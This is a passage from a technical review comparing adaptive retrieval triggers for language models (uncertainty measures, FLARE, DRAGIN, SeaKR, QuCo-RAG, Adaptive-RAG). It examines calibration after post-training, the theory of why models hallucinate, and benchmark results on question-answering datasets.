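Searches triggered by uncertainty help only if the uncertainty reflects what the model knows. In the broadest test of this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods on 500 questions from each of six datasets: Natural Questions, SQuAD, TriviaQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Eight were complete retrieval systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR and three versions of Rowen. The other 27 were general uncertainty measures, such as the average token entropy of an answer. Every method used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, and searched Wikipedia with BM25.

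For each of the 27 simple measures, the model first answered the question without documents, and the system computed a score from that answer. A small classifier, fitted to training questions from the same dataset, then determined whether the system would search once.

The researchers separately measured answer quality, efficiency and how well each uncertainty signal tracked what the model knew. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer. To test the signals, they checked how well each one separated the questions the model got right without documents from those it got wrong.

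### Recognizing answerable questions

These are the AUROC values for four of the retrieval systems and two of the simple measures. Maximum entropy is the entropy of the most uncertain token in the answer.

| Signal | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
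| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Rowen (both checks) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

DRAGIN's signal was close to chance at predicting wrong answers on every dataset, and FLARE's was only slightly better. Mean entropy, which uses only the token probabilities of one answer, beat both on every dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DRAGIN and FLARE because they decide whether to retrieve several times within one answer. A signal that picks out the right sentence to look up may still be poor at predicting whether the whole answer will be wrong.

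SeaKR, which compares the model's hidden states, had the highest AUROC of these signals on the three single-step datasets and the lowest, 0.37, on 2WikiMultihopQA. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model knows on complex questions. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but 0.37 means that SeaKR's uncertainty was usually higher when the model was right than when it was wrong. A system that searched when this uncertainty passed a threshold would tend to search more often for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong.

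Rowen's values were also mostly below 0.5, but the evaluators may have read Rowen's score backwards. They classed it as confident on nearly every question, even though it made about seven or more searches per question.

### Good answers from a poor trigger

The ranking based on final answers is very different. This table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average number of searches and model calls per question.

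| Method | TriviaQA, correct | Searches | Model calls | 2WikiMultihopQA, correct | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 63.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 31.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search once | 61.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 37.4 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 60.8 | 2.74 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 4.38 | 4.4 |
| FLARE | 64.8 | 1.39 | 2.1 | 42.4 | 2.85 | 3.9 |
| DRAGIN | 66.6 | 2.06 | 4.1 | 45.6 | 2.92 | 5.8 |
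| SeaKR | 65.6 | 1.00 | 14.6 | 39.8 | 2.44 | 12.3 |
| Rowen (both checks) | 65.6 | 6.93 | 53.4 | 44.4 | 7.85 | 61.8 |
| Mean entropy | 65.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 37.8 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 65.0 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 37.6 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

DRAGIN had the most correct answers on both datasets, but its AUROC was close to chance (0.5), at 0.52 on one and 0.46 on the other. Its success on 2WikiMultihopQA therefore cannot be due to recognizing which questions the model could answer. IRCoT scored almost the same without an uncertainty trigger, so the gain probably came from searching several times with new queries.

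Across the whole comparison, the correlation between answer accuracy and AUROC was −0.02. Rankings by accuracy and by AUROC agreed better among the 27 simple measures, probably because these all used the same single search and differed only in which questions received it. Complete systems also differ in what they search for, how many times they search and how they use the results, and these differences can easily outweigh the quality of the trigger.

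Maximum entropy was a useful search trigger on TriviaQA. The model searched for 22% of the questions and got 65.0% right, compared with 63.6% when it never searched and 61.0% when it always searched. Searching for the same number of randomly chosen questions would be expected to give 63.0%, so choosing by entropy added about 2 points, or ten questions out of 500. The lead over never searching was only seven questions, which is well within chance because each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The reduction in searches is much clearer, since the model skipped the search for 78% of the questions.

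On Natural Questions, searching for every question raised accuracy from 44.6% to 49.6%. Using lexical similarity, which compares the wording of several sampled answers, to decide when to search gave 51.2% accuracy with searches for 58% of the questions. Searching for a random 58% of the questions would give about 47.5%. This is probably the best evidence in the comparison that uncertainty can identify searches worth skipping.

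SeaKR had the opposite problem on TriviaQA. Its AUROC of 0.78 was the best of all the signals in the tables, but the evaluation classed it as uncertain on every question. At the threshold used, it averaged one search per question, the same as always searching once. The researchers kept that threshold from SeaKR's original tests because it gave the best results among those they tried.

### Why simple measures kept searching

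On the multi-hop datasets, the 27 simple measures rarely skipped a search. Each triggered a search for at least 87% of the questions on 2WikiMultihopQA, 90% on HotpotQA and 97% on MuSiQue. On SQuAD, each triggered a search for at least 92% of the questions, and they all scored between 31.2% and 31.8%, although their AUROC values differed widely.

The model's low success rate explains much of this. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome skips the search only when it estimates that the model has a better than 50% chance of answering correctly unaided. On MuSiQue, where only 10.6% of unaided answers were right, a signal value would have to be more than eight times as common among right answers as among wrong ones (0.894/0.106 = 8.4) for the classifier to skip the search. A signal with an AUROC of 0.67 rarely provides evidence that strong. On TriviaQA, the model was right 63.6% of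 the time, so a classifier with no information would skip every search.

This also makes accuracy a misleading measure of such a classifier. On MuSiQue, DRAGIN treated every question as one whose answer the model didn't know. That was true of 89.4% of the questions, so DRAGIN's accuracy was high, but its AUROC was only 0.49, where 0.5 is chance.

A better signal would not have prevented many searches on MuSiQue either. The comparison includes an ideal detector that searches exactly when the model's unaided answer is wrong, and it still searched for 89% of the questions.

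### What the call counts leave out

Rowen made by far the most model calls of any system. The version that compares answers across both languages and models made between 53 and 80 calls per question, while the simple measures needed at most two. On MuSiQue, that version made 80.2 model calls and 9.5 searches per question and got 10.2% right, slightly less than the 10.6% the model got right unaided.

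The count of model calls is too low for the uncertainty measures based on sampling. Lexical similarity averaged 1.6 calls per question on Natural Questions, which is one initial answer plus 0.58 answers written after a search. The total apparently leaves out the additional samples that this measure compares. Mean and maximum entropy need only the initial answer, so their low counts are accurate. The researchers report that computing all the uncertainty measures together took less than an hour, compared with 6 hours to run SeaKR and 18 each for DRAGIN and FLARE.

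The scoring rule also affects how methods rank on answer accuracy. When a response only has to contain an accepted answer, longer responses can score higher. On Natural Questions, Rowen scored 49.4% under this rule but 0.2% on exact match. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN led maximum entropy under this rule but trailed it slightly on exact match, 58.4% to 59.8%.

All this evidence comes from one small model, one retriever and questions with short answers. Larger models know more, which would change both the share of questions that need a search and the classifier's default choice. The simple measures also had a small advantage, because the researchers fitted several kinds of classifier for each measure and reported the best one.

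### Moving a trigger to a new dataset

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted each classifier on one dataset and tested it on the others. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its previous value. The classifiers' ability to identify what the model knew declined more, sometimes severely, and never improved. The number of searches changed most and tended to rise.

The losses in accuracy were small partly because searching often helped. On most of these datasets, a transferred trigger that searches more than necessary increases the number of searches without making the answers worse. TriviaQA is the exception because always searching lowered accuracy there. All 27 measures lost accuracy on it, by between 1.8% and 6.8% of their previous scores. Maximum entropy lost 4.8%, which would reduce its score from 65.0% to about 61.9%, below the score for never searching.

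All 27 measures improved on MuSiQue, by up to 9.6% of their previous scores. For a measure with 10% accuracy, that is at most one percentage point, or about five questions. Skipping searches did no harm there because searching didn't help. These gains and losses are therefore weak evidence of whether the signal still tracked what the model knew.

Of the five measures the researchers studied most closely, the laplacian measure, which builds a graph from the similarities between sampled answers, transferred worst. The differences among the other four were not clear enough to recommend one over another for use on new data.

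### Learned falsehoods and confident guesses

A language model learns to predict its training text, including the errors in it. If 90% of the passages that answer a question repeat a misconception, a model that predicts those passages well will give the misconception a probability of about 0.9. The model is then confident in a false answer even though it is well calibrated to its training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that methods that check whether repeated answers agree can also miss consistent errors of this kind.

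Other falsehoods are guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues blame how most benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer gets 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will therefore favor models that guess.

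They tested whether models can hold back when errors cost points. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, and the questions were the 4,326 in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The prompt stated how the researchers would score the answers. One of the rules was equivalent to 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model with probability p of being right should then answer only if

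p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.75

All four models had negative scores under this rule, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct. Their scores were also negative when the penalty was 9, where answering makes sense only above 90% confidence. A system that searched only when these models declined to answer would miss many errors.

But a model that guesses may still have a reliable internal signal. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A trigger that compared the attempts would have started a search, even though each reply looked certain. In the 2026 experiment, all four models made fewer errors when each answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed.

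### Facts that appear once in training

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if they were in its training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday. They proved that a model that predicts such text well must invent some of these facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

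The argument relies on a statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about people's lunches, and 500 of them appear exactly once. The estimate is that about half (500/1,000) of the lunch statements in new text will be ones the model has not seen. A good predictor must therefore give about half of its probability to unseen statements. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen statements it generates will be false.

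In its simplest form, the result is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of the n training statements that appear exactly once, F is the number of true statements of this kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. The inequality holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, assuming unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. With a million training statements, the last term is only 0.007.

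The third term can be much larger. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so 300F/H is 0.82. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, the right-hand side is negative and the formula gives no useful lower bound. Kalai and colleagues (2026) cover this case and conclude that a newly pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

Later work gives reasons not to use the formula to make predictions about real models. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, the error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound rules nothing out. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients and found that they varied greatly with model type, model capacity and the data. The general relationship between rare facts and false statements is better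 supported than any particular rate.

Errors on rare facts are easier for a search trigger to catch than errors on common ones. A model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over many dates, which gives high entropy and inconsistent samples. Kalai and Vempala's theorem explains why a well-calibrated model produces false statements, but not why it would produce them with high confidence. Their theory gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in training, so those errors must have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

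### What post-training does to confidence

Pretraining creates a base model that continues text. Developers then post-train it into an assistant, first with example conversations and later usually with rewards for preferred or correct answers. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam and found that reinforcement learning had made its calibration worse. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but newer experiments on open models found the same effect and help explain it.

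Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied calibration over the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, however they are worded, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of math problems.

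Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the pretraining loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer on those questions. Pretraining should produce this adjustment if the model can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed, which does not require identifying the correct answer.

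Training on rewards does not have the same effect, because rewarding the best answer can favor putting as much probability as possible on one choice. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the one that had been through both training on example conversations and preference training was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the version trained only on example conversations were better calibrated.

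Step-by-step reasoning also weakened calibration, at least on math problems. A model often cannot predict its final answer before it has reasoned, so the explanation for good calibration no longer applies. Base models became underconfident. On simple math problems, the most common of their 50 answers was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. A trigger based on disagreement between samples could therefore start needless searches.

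In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They tested six open models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and used the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that answer. The table shows the expected calibration error.

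| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. It raised calibration error by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The effect varied widely between models. The smaller Llama model, the one used in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison, was affected far less than the smaller Gemma model.

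The researchers then asked each model how confident it was in an answer, presenting the answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 0.16 to 0.27 on average depending on how they asked. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining. A retrieval trigger that asks the model to rate a draft could also present the draft as the user's.

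Despite its worse calibration, the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B still had informative token probabilities, with AUROC values of 0.62 to 0.74 for mean entropy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers will keep damaging calibration as long as they optimize for accuracy alone, so a new version of a model may need a new threshold even if it is more accurate.

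### Uncertainty after the first search

A system that can search repeatedly has to judge the model's uncertainty again once retrieved documents are in the prompt. A low uncertainty score could then mean that the documents settled the question, or only that the model is copying from them. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty measures in this situation on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both from 2023 or 2024. They used 3,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

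Any document tended to lower uncertainty on PopQA, even one chosen because it was irrelevant. The Degree Matrix measure, which rises when sampled answers differ, averaged 0.52 for Llama 2 without documents, 0.32 with an irrelevant document, 0.12 with BM25's results and 0.05 with a relevant document. For Mistral, it fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.05 with an irrelevant document, lower than the 0.07 with BM25's results. A threshold of 0.3 usually triggered a first search for Mistral but would almost never trigger a second, whether or not the first had found anything useful.

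Soudani and colleagues then set out five axioms for how uncertainty should change after a search. The table shows the average Degree Matrix scores for Llama 2 on PopQA. The first four rows use documents from BM25, and the last uses irrelevant ones.

| What happens to the answer | Uncertainty should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same and is right | fall | 0.220 | 0.048 |
| Stays the same and is wrong | rise | 0.286 | 0.101 |
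| Changes from wrong to right | fall | 0.547 | 0.044 |
| Changes from right to wrong | rise | 0.320 | 0.128 |
| Stays the same, with an irrelevant document | stay about the same | 0.256 | 0.309 |

Uncertainty fell in all four of the first cases, including the two where it should have risen. The rules for those two cases assume that the documents contradict the model's wrong answer, but BM25 may have found nothing useful. The test with documents known to be relevant is therefore more convincing. When Llama 2 switched from a right answer to a wrong one despite having such a document, its average uncertainty score still fell, from 0.463 to 0.140.

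The last row helps explain the effect of irrelevant documents. Llama 2's uncertainty fell overall, but not on questions where the model kept its answer. The decline must therefore have come from questions where the document led the model to a different answer, which it then repeated more consistently. This is particularly bad for a retrieval trigger, because the model becomes more certain of an answer that the document cannot support.

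After a search, scores still averaged lower for right answers (about 0.05) than for wrong ones (0.10 to 0.13), so a separate, much lower threshold for later searches might work. The separation is modest, though. With documents from a dense retriever, four measures had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.64 on PopQA.

Soudani and colleagues proposed a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by

1.20 − (0.05 × E + 0.05 × R₁ + 0.90 × R₂)

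E is close to 1 if the answers with and without documents mean the same thing. R₁ and R₂ measure how well the documents support the model's answers before and after it receives them. The system multiplies the score by 0.20 if the answer stays the same and the documents fully support it, and by 1.20 if the answer changes and the documents support neither version.

When a separate fact-checking model supplied the support scores, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. Because R₂ has nearly all the weight, most of the improvement probably comes from checking the answer against the documents. Even with the correction, uncertainty rose in only 41% of the PopQA cases where Llama 2 changed a right answer to a wrong one, up from 29%.

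Binz, Soudani and Hasibi (2026) apply a related idea to questions about images in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their system measures how the probability of an answer changes when it removes the image, the retrieved text or both, and a trained model combines these changes into one score. The score's AUROC averaged 0.88 on the kinds of data used in training, but the results were mixed when the researchers applied the method to a different answering model.

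Neither study tested its scores as a trigger for further searches, and both used short answers. The problem should matter most for systems like DRAGIN, which keep retrieved passages in the prompt when deciding whether to search again. FLARE is less affected because it drafts each sentence without documents, although the answer so far may already contain claims taken from them. SeaKR keeps the passage that leaves the model least uncertain. If SeaKR's hidden-state score behaves like the measures Soudani and colleagues tested, it could distinguish relevant from irrelevant passages fairly well with Llama 2, but hardly at all with Mistral.

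A model's confidence can drift further from what it knows over a long run. In tests of agents, Lin and colleagues found overconfidence that appeared only at late stages and was hidden when they averaged across all stages. An operator who checks a trigger only on the first search could miss this overconfidence.

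## Triggers that do not rely on the model's confidence

A trigger can avoid the problem of misplaced confidence by using a signal other than the model's confidence. The popularity threshold on PopQA used Wikipedia page views. *QuCo-RAG*, which Min, Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, instead counts how often names occur in the text used to train a language model. The model probably learned little about a name that is rare in that text, and any connection in its output between two names that never occur together there may be made up. Triggers that use only the wording and subject of the question need less computation.

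### Counting names in training text

QuCo-RAG makes a frequency check before the model writes anything. A small extraction model picks out the entities in the question, such as people and films, and the system looks up how often each one occurs in the training text. It searches if

mean of freq(e) over all entities e in the question < 1,000

The system uses the question itself as the query. Because the rule uses the mean count, a common entity can prevent a search even when another is rare. If one entity occurs 40 times and another 50,000 times, the mean is 25,020, so the system does not search.

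After each sentence the model writes, the system makes a pair check:

1. The extraction model turns the sentence into triplets (h, r, t), each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. "Film X was directed by Y" becomes (Film X, directed by, Y).
2. For each triplet, the system computes cooc(h, t), the number of places in the training text where both entities occur within about 1,000 tokens.
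3. It searches if the smallest cooc(h, t) in the sentence is below 1, meaning that at least one pair never occurs together.
4. The query consists of the head entity and the relation, without the tail. The model rewrites the sentence using the results.

The count ignores the relation because the same relation can have many wordings, such as "employed by" and "worked at", while names vary less.

In one example, a model wrongly named Mario Camerini as the director of a film. DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to the false name and high uncertainty to "Il", a word copied from the question. The pair check found that the film and Camerini never occurred together, so it triggered a search. The query left out Camerini's name, whereas a FLARE query can contain a false name that the model wrote confidently.

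Another question, which needs both checks, asks for the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*. Without documents, the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and DRAGIN then searched for Maslennikov's mother. QuCo-RAG's frequency check found that the film's title was rare, and the first search led the model to the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gave a made-up name for his mother, "Anna Żuławski". That pair of names had a count of zero, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found Małgorzata Braunek.

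The counts come from an index of the roughly 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2, a family of open models. Each lookup takes milliseconds. A local copy of the index needs about 28 terabytes of disk space but no graphics card.

### Results on OLMo-2

Min and colleagues reran the earlier methods from their released code on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, with exact match in percent and the average number of searches per question:

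| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match | Searches | HotpotQA, exact match | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20.1 | 0 | 22.6 | 0 |
| One search | 23.7 | 1.00 | 29.7 | 1.00 |
| Every sentence | 21.1 | 4.96 | 14.5 | 6.91 |
| FLARE | 22.9 | 1.03 | 20.3 | 3.39 |
| DRAGIN | 22.8 | 1.27 | 17.5 | 3.24 |
| ETC | 23.4 | 1.25 | 25.1 | 0.79 |
| SeaKR | 25.3 | 1.39 | 24.8 | 1.29 |
| QuCo-RAG | 32.7 | 2.61 | 35.3 | 4.47 |

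QuCo-RAG beat the next-best method by 7.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 5.6 on HotpotQA, and by 5.3 to 12.0 points with the larger OLMo-2 models. Of the confidence triggers, only SeaKR beat a single search, and only on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, FLARE and DRAGIN scored lower than the model did without documents.

QuCo-RAG also searched more often than any of the confidence triggers in this table, so part of its lead may come from extra searching. Extra searching can't explain all of it, though, because with the 13-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG averaged 1.70 searches and scored 35.0%, while DRAGIN averaged 1.96 and scored 19.5%.

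### Closed models, long answers and medical questions

OpenAI does not publish the training text of its GPT models, so Min and colleagues used the OLMo-2 counts as an approximation for those models. The table shows exact match in percent.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4.1 | 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat | HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA, GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 54.7 | 50.1 | 40.1 | 37.7 |
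| One search | 60.0 | 51.0 | 38.8 | 42.9 |
| Every sentence | 59.5 | 47.3 | 25.9 | 19.0 |
| Built-in web search | 42.9 | 48.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| FLARE | 49.8 | not possible | 38.7 | not possible |
| QuCo-RAG | 64.6 | 59.7 | 48.2 | 48.4 |

QuCo-RAG again scored highest, but the only method with a confidence trigger it was compared against was FLARE on GPT-4.1. Some of the baselines also look too weak. GPT-4.1 answered 40.1% of the HotpotQA questions unaided but only 8.9% with its own web search. Web access is unlikely to cause so large a drop, so the answer format or the way the system extracted answers probably lowered the score. Format may also have inflated QuCo-RAG's lead. On 2WikiMultihopQA with GPT-4.1, it led the next-best method by 4.6 points on exact match but only 1.0 on F1.

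On ASQA, which calls for longer answers, QuCo-RAG scored 28.5 on the main combined measure and a single search scored 26.5. This measure is the square root of the product of ROUGE-L, which counts wording shared with a reference answer, and Disambig-F1, which measures how well the answer covers the different readings of the question. QuCo-RAG's ROUGE-L was 28.9, so its Disambig-F1 must have been about 28.1 (28.5² / 28.9). The same calculation gives 30.9 for a single search. QuCo-RAG therefore led because its wording was closer to the references, even though a single search covered the correct answers better.

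On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, QuCo-RAG answered 66.4% correctly with 0.93 searches per question, FLARE 63.4% with 2.79, and the model alone 55.2%. FLARE used about nine times as many tokens as QuCo-RAG, apparently because unusual medical terms kept setting off its trigger. Min and colleagues do not report results for searching once per question, which would have required almost the same number of searches as QuCo-RAG and is the comparison an operator would most want.

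### Better timing or better queries

On 2WikiMultihopQA with the smallest OLMo-2, the full system scored 32.7%, compared with 30.2% using only the pair check and 27.6% using only the frequency check.

The frequency check uses the question as its query, just as a single search does, so comparing the two should isolate the choice of which questions to search for. The check searched on 76% of the questions and scored 27.6%, against 23.7% for searching on all of them. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that entity frequency picks out the questions worth a search. Their own breakdown of the results by frequency contradicts them. Grouping its rows at the threshold of 1,000 gives:

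| Mean entity frequency | Questions | Right without searching | Right with one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 751 | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Above 1,000 | 249 | 24.9% | 29.3% |

Entity frequency predicted what the model knew. But a search helped slightly more on common entities than on rare ones, so skipping it for the common ones should have lowered the overall score from 23.5% to 22.4%. The reported 27.6% must come from some other difference between the two systems. The threshold also hardly mattered. Exact match stayed between 32.2% and 32.7% as the threshold rose from 1,000 to 10 million, a value that should trigger a search on nearly every question. Searching once at the start of every question would probably work just as well.

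The pair check contributed more, but it changes both when the system searches and what it searches for. Separating these effects would require a baseline that searches after every sentence with the same kind of query, a head entity and a relation, but the every-sentence baseline used the whole previous sentence as its query. When the system required at least 20 co-occurrences instead of one, searches rose from 2.61 to 3.23 per question and exact match rose to 34.3%, so the default rule was skipping some useful searches. Better queries accounted for most of the gain in the FLARE and DRAGIN experiments, and the same may well be true here.

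### What a count can miss

Co-occurrence counts do help predict whether a claim is true. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao et al., 2026), which shares two authors with *QuCo-RAG*, checked 700 sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B. Of the sentences with a count of zero, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more. The counts also flagged errors that a language model missed. For example, GPT-4o-mini accepted the false claim that Jennifer Coolidge appears in the film *Grown Ups*, although the two names had a count of zero.

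A high count is much weaker evidence. Llama wrote that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres for the 1975 Stanley Cup with a Game 5 victory on May 19. The Flyers did beat the Sabres, but in Game 6 on May 27. The check missed the error because it covered only the two teams, which had a count of 16,484 as a pair. Outdated claims have the same problem, since a company and its former chief executive will appear together in thousands of documents.

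To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each dataset and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The pair check had flagged 52% of these sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of the sentences it missed paired entities that occur together but stated the wrong relation between them. These errors can spread, because the false name may become the head entity of the next query.

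An optional extra check triggers a search if the head, relation and tail never occur together as one phrase. It raised the detection rates to 81% and 77% and exact match by 2.4 and 2.1 points. It also increased searches by 39% to 51%, presumably because many true claims never appear in exactly those words. Min and colleagues do not report how often either check flagged a true sentence.

False alarms are likely whenever a fact is newer than the index or is written with another form of a name, such as "NYC" for "New York City". Retrieval does not change the count, so if the model finds a report of last week's match and correctly copies the result, the new pair still has a count of zero and triggers another search.

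Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, compared corpus counts with model confidence, using two open models and the 1.3-trillion-token text they were trained on. The frequency of the question's phrases in that text predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The average token probability of the answer, a plain confidence signal, did better on all three datasets. Adding the counts to this signal brought a small gain on TriviaQA and a larger but very noisy one on Natural Questions. The study counted single phrases instead of pairs, so its results bear more on the frequency check than on the pair check.

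For a closed model, a count of zero in another corpus does not prove that the model never saw the fact. This may matter less than it seems, because Fan and colleagues took their counts from Wikipedia rather than Llama's training text, and the counts still correlated with factual accuracy. The pair check may therefore work mainly as a crude fact-check that has little to do with what a particular model has learned.

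### Sorting questions by complexity

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek et al., 2024) trained a small classifier to choose one of three strategies based on the question: no search, one search, or repeated searching with IRCoT. To train it, they labelled each sample question with the simplest strategy that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they labelled questions from single-step datasets as needing one search and those from multi-hop datasets as needing repeated searching.

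The evaluation used six datasets with 500 questions each, half of them multi-hop. The models tested are now obsolete. Times are relative to the time taken by a single search. The oracle always picks the right label.

| Strategy | FLAN-T5-XL, exact match | Time | GPT-3.5, exact match | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.9 | 0.11 | 35.8 | 0.71 |
| One search | 34.8 | 1.00 | 34.7 | 1.00 |
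| Adaptive-RAG | 37.2 | 3.60 | 38.0 | 1.46 |
| Repeated searching | 39.0 | 8.81 | 38.1 | 3.33 |
| Oracle | 45.0 | 2.11 | 47.7 | 1.03 |

With GPT-3.5, Adaptive-RAG almost matched repeated searching in less than half the time, even though its classifier, tested with FLAN-T5-XL, chose the labeled strategy only 54.5% of the time. Of the questions the model could answer unaided, the classifier correctly assigned 31% to no search, but needlessly assigned 47% to one search and 22% to repeated searching. Only 3% of the questions labeled for repeated searching got no search.

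In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Adaptive-RAG matched IRCoT's score of 45.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, with 2.64 searches per question instead of 4.38. On HotpotQA it scored 41.4%, below IRCoT's 43.8%. It saved almost no searches on Natural Questions, where it searched 0.98 times per question and scored the same as always searching.

Some of the classifier's success may come from recognizing the style of each dataset, since single-step and multi-hop questions look different. *Hi-Q* (2026) describes a test on MuSiQue alone, where every question is multi-hop, so that clue is useless and a classifier has little to gain over always searching repeatedly. The classifier sent 959 of 1,000 questions to repeated searching and 41 to one search. It scored 26.4% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, compared with 27.3% for always searching repeatedly. The paper also objects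 more generally that whether one search is enough depends on what it returns, which cannot be determined from the question.

Classifiers like this remain in use. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* lists Adaptive-RAG among several methods that choose a strategy before retrieval. Another of these methods, Flare-Aug, lets the user set the balance between accuracy and resource use.

### Popularity, question type and other features

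In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) used simpler information about the question. Their 27 features include the page views of its entities, the number of facts about them in Wikidata, and the probability that the question asks for a count, a comparison or a yes-or-no answer. A classifier uses these features to decide whether to run a single search. They reused the Llama 3.1 8B answers from Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison, so the two studies' results are directly comparable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with searches per question in brackets.

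| Trigger | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0) | 63.6 (0) | 31.8 (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6 (1.00) | 61.0 (1.00) | 37.4 (1.00) |
| Entity popularity | 49.8 (0.92) | 63.2 (0.15) | 35.6 (0.84) |
| Question type | 49.6 (0.88) | 64.0 (0.29) | 35.6 (0.74) |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6 (0.73) | 65.0 (0.22) | 37.6 (0.95) |

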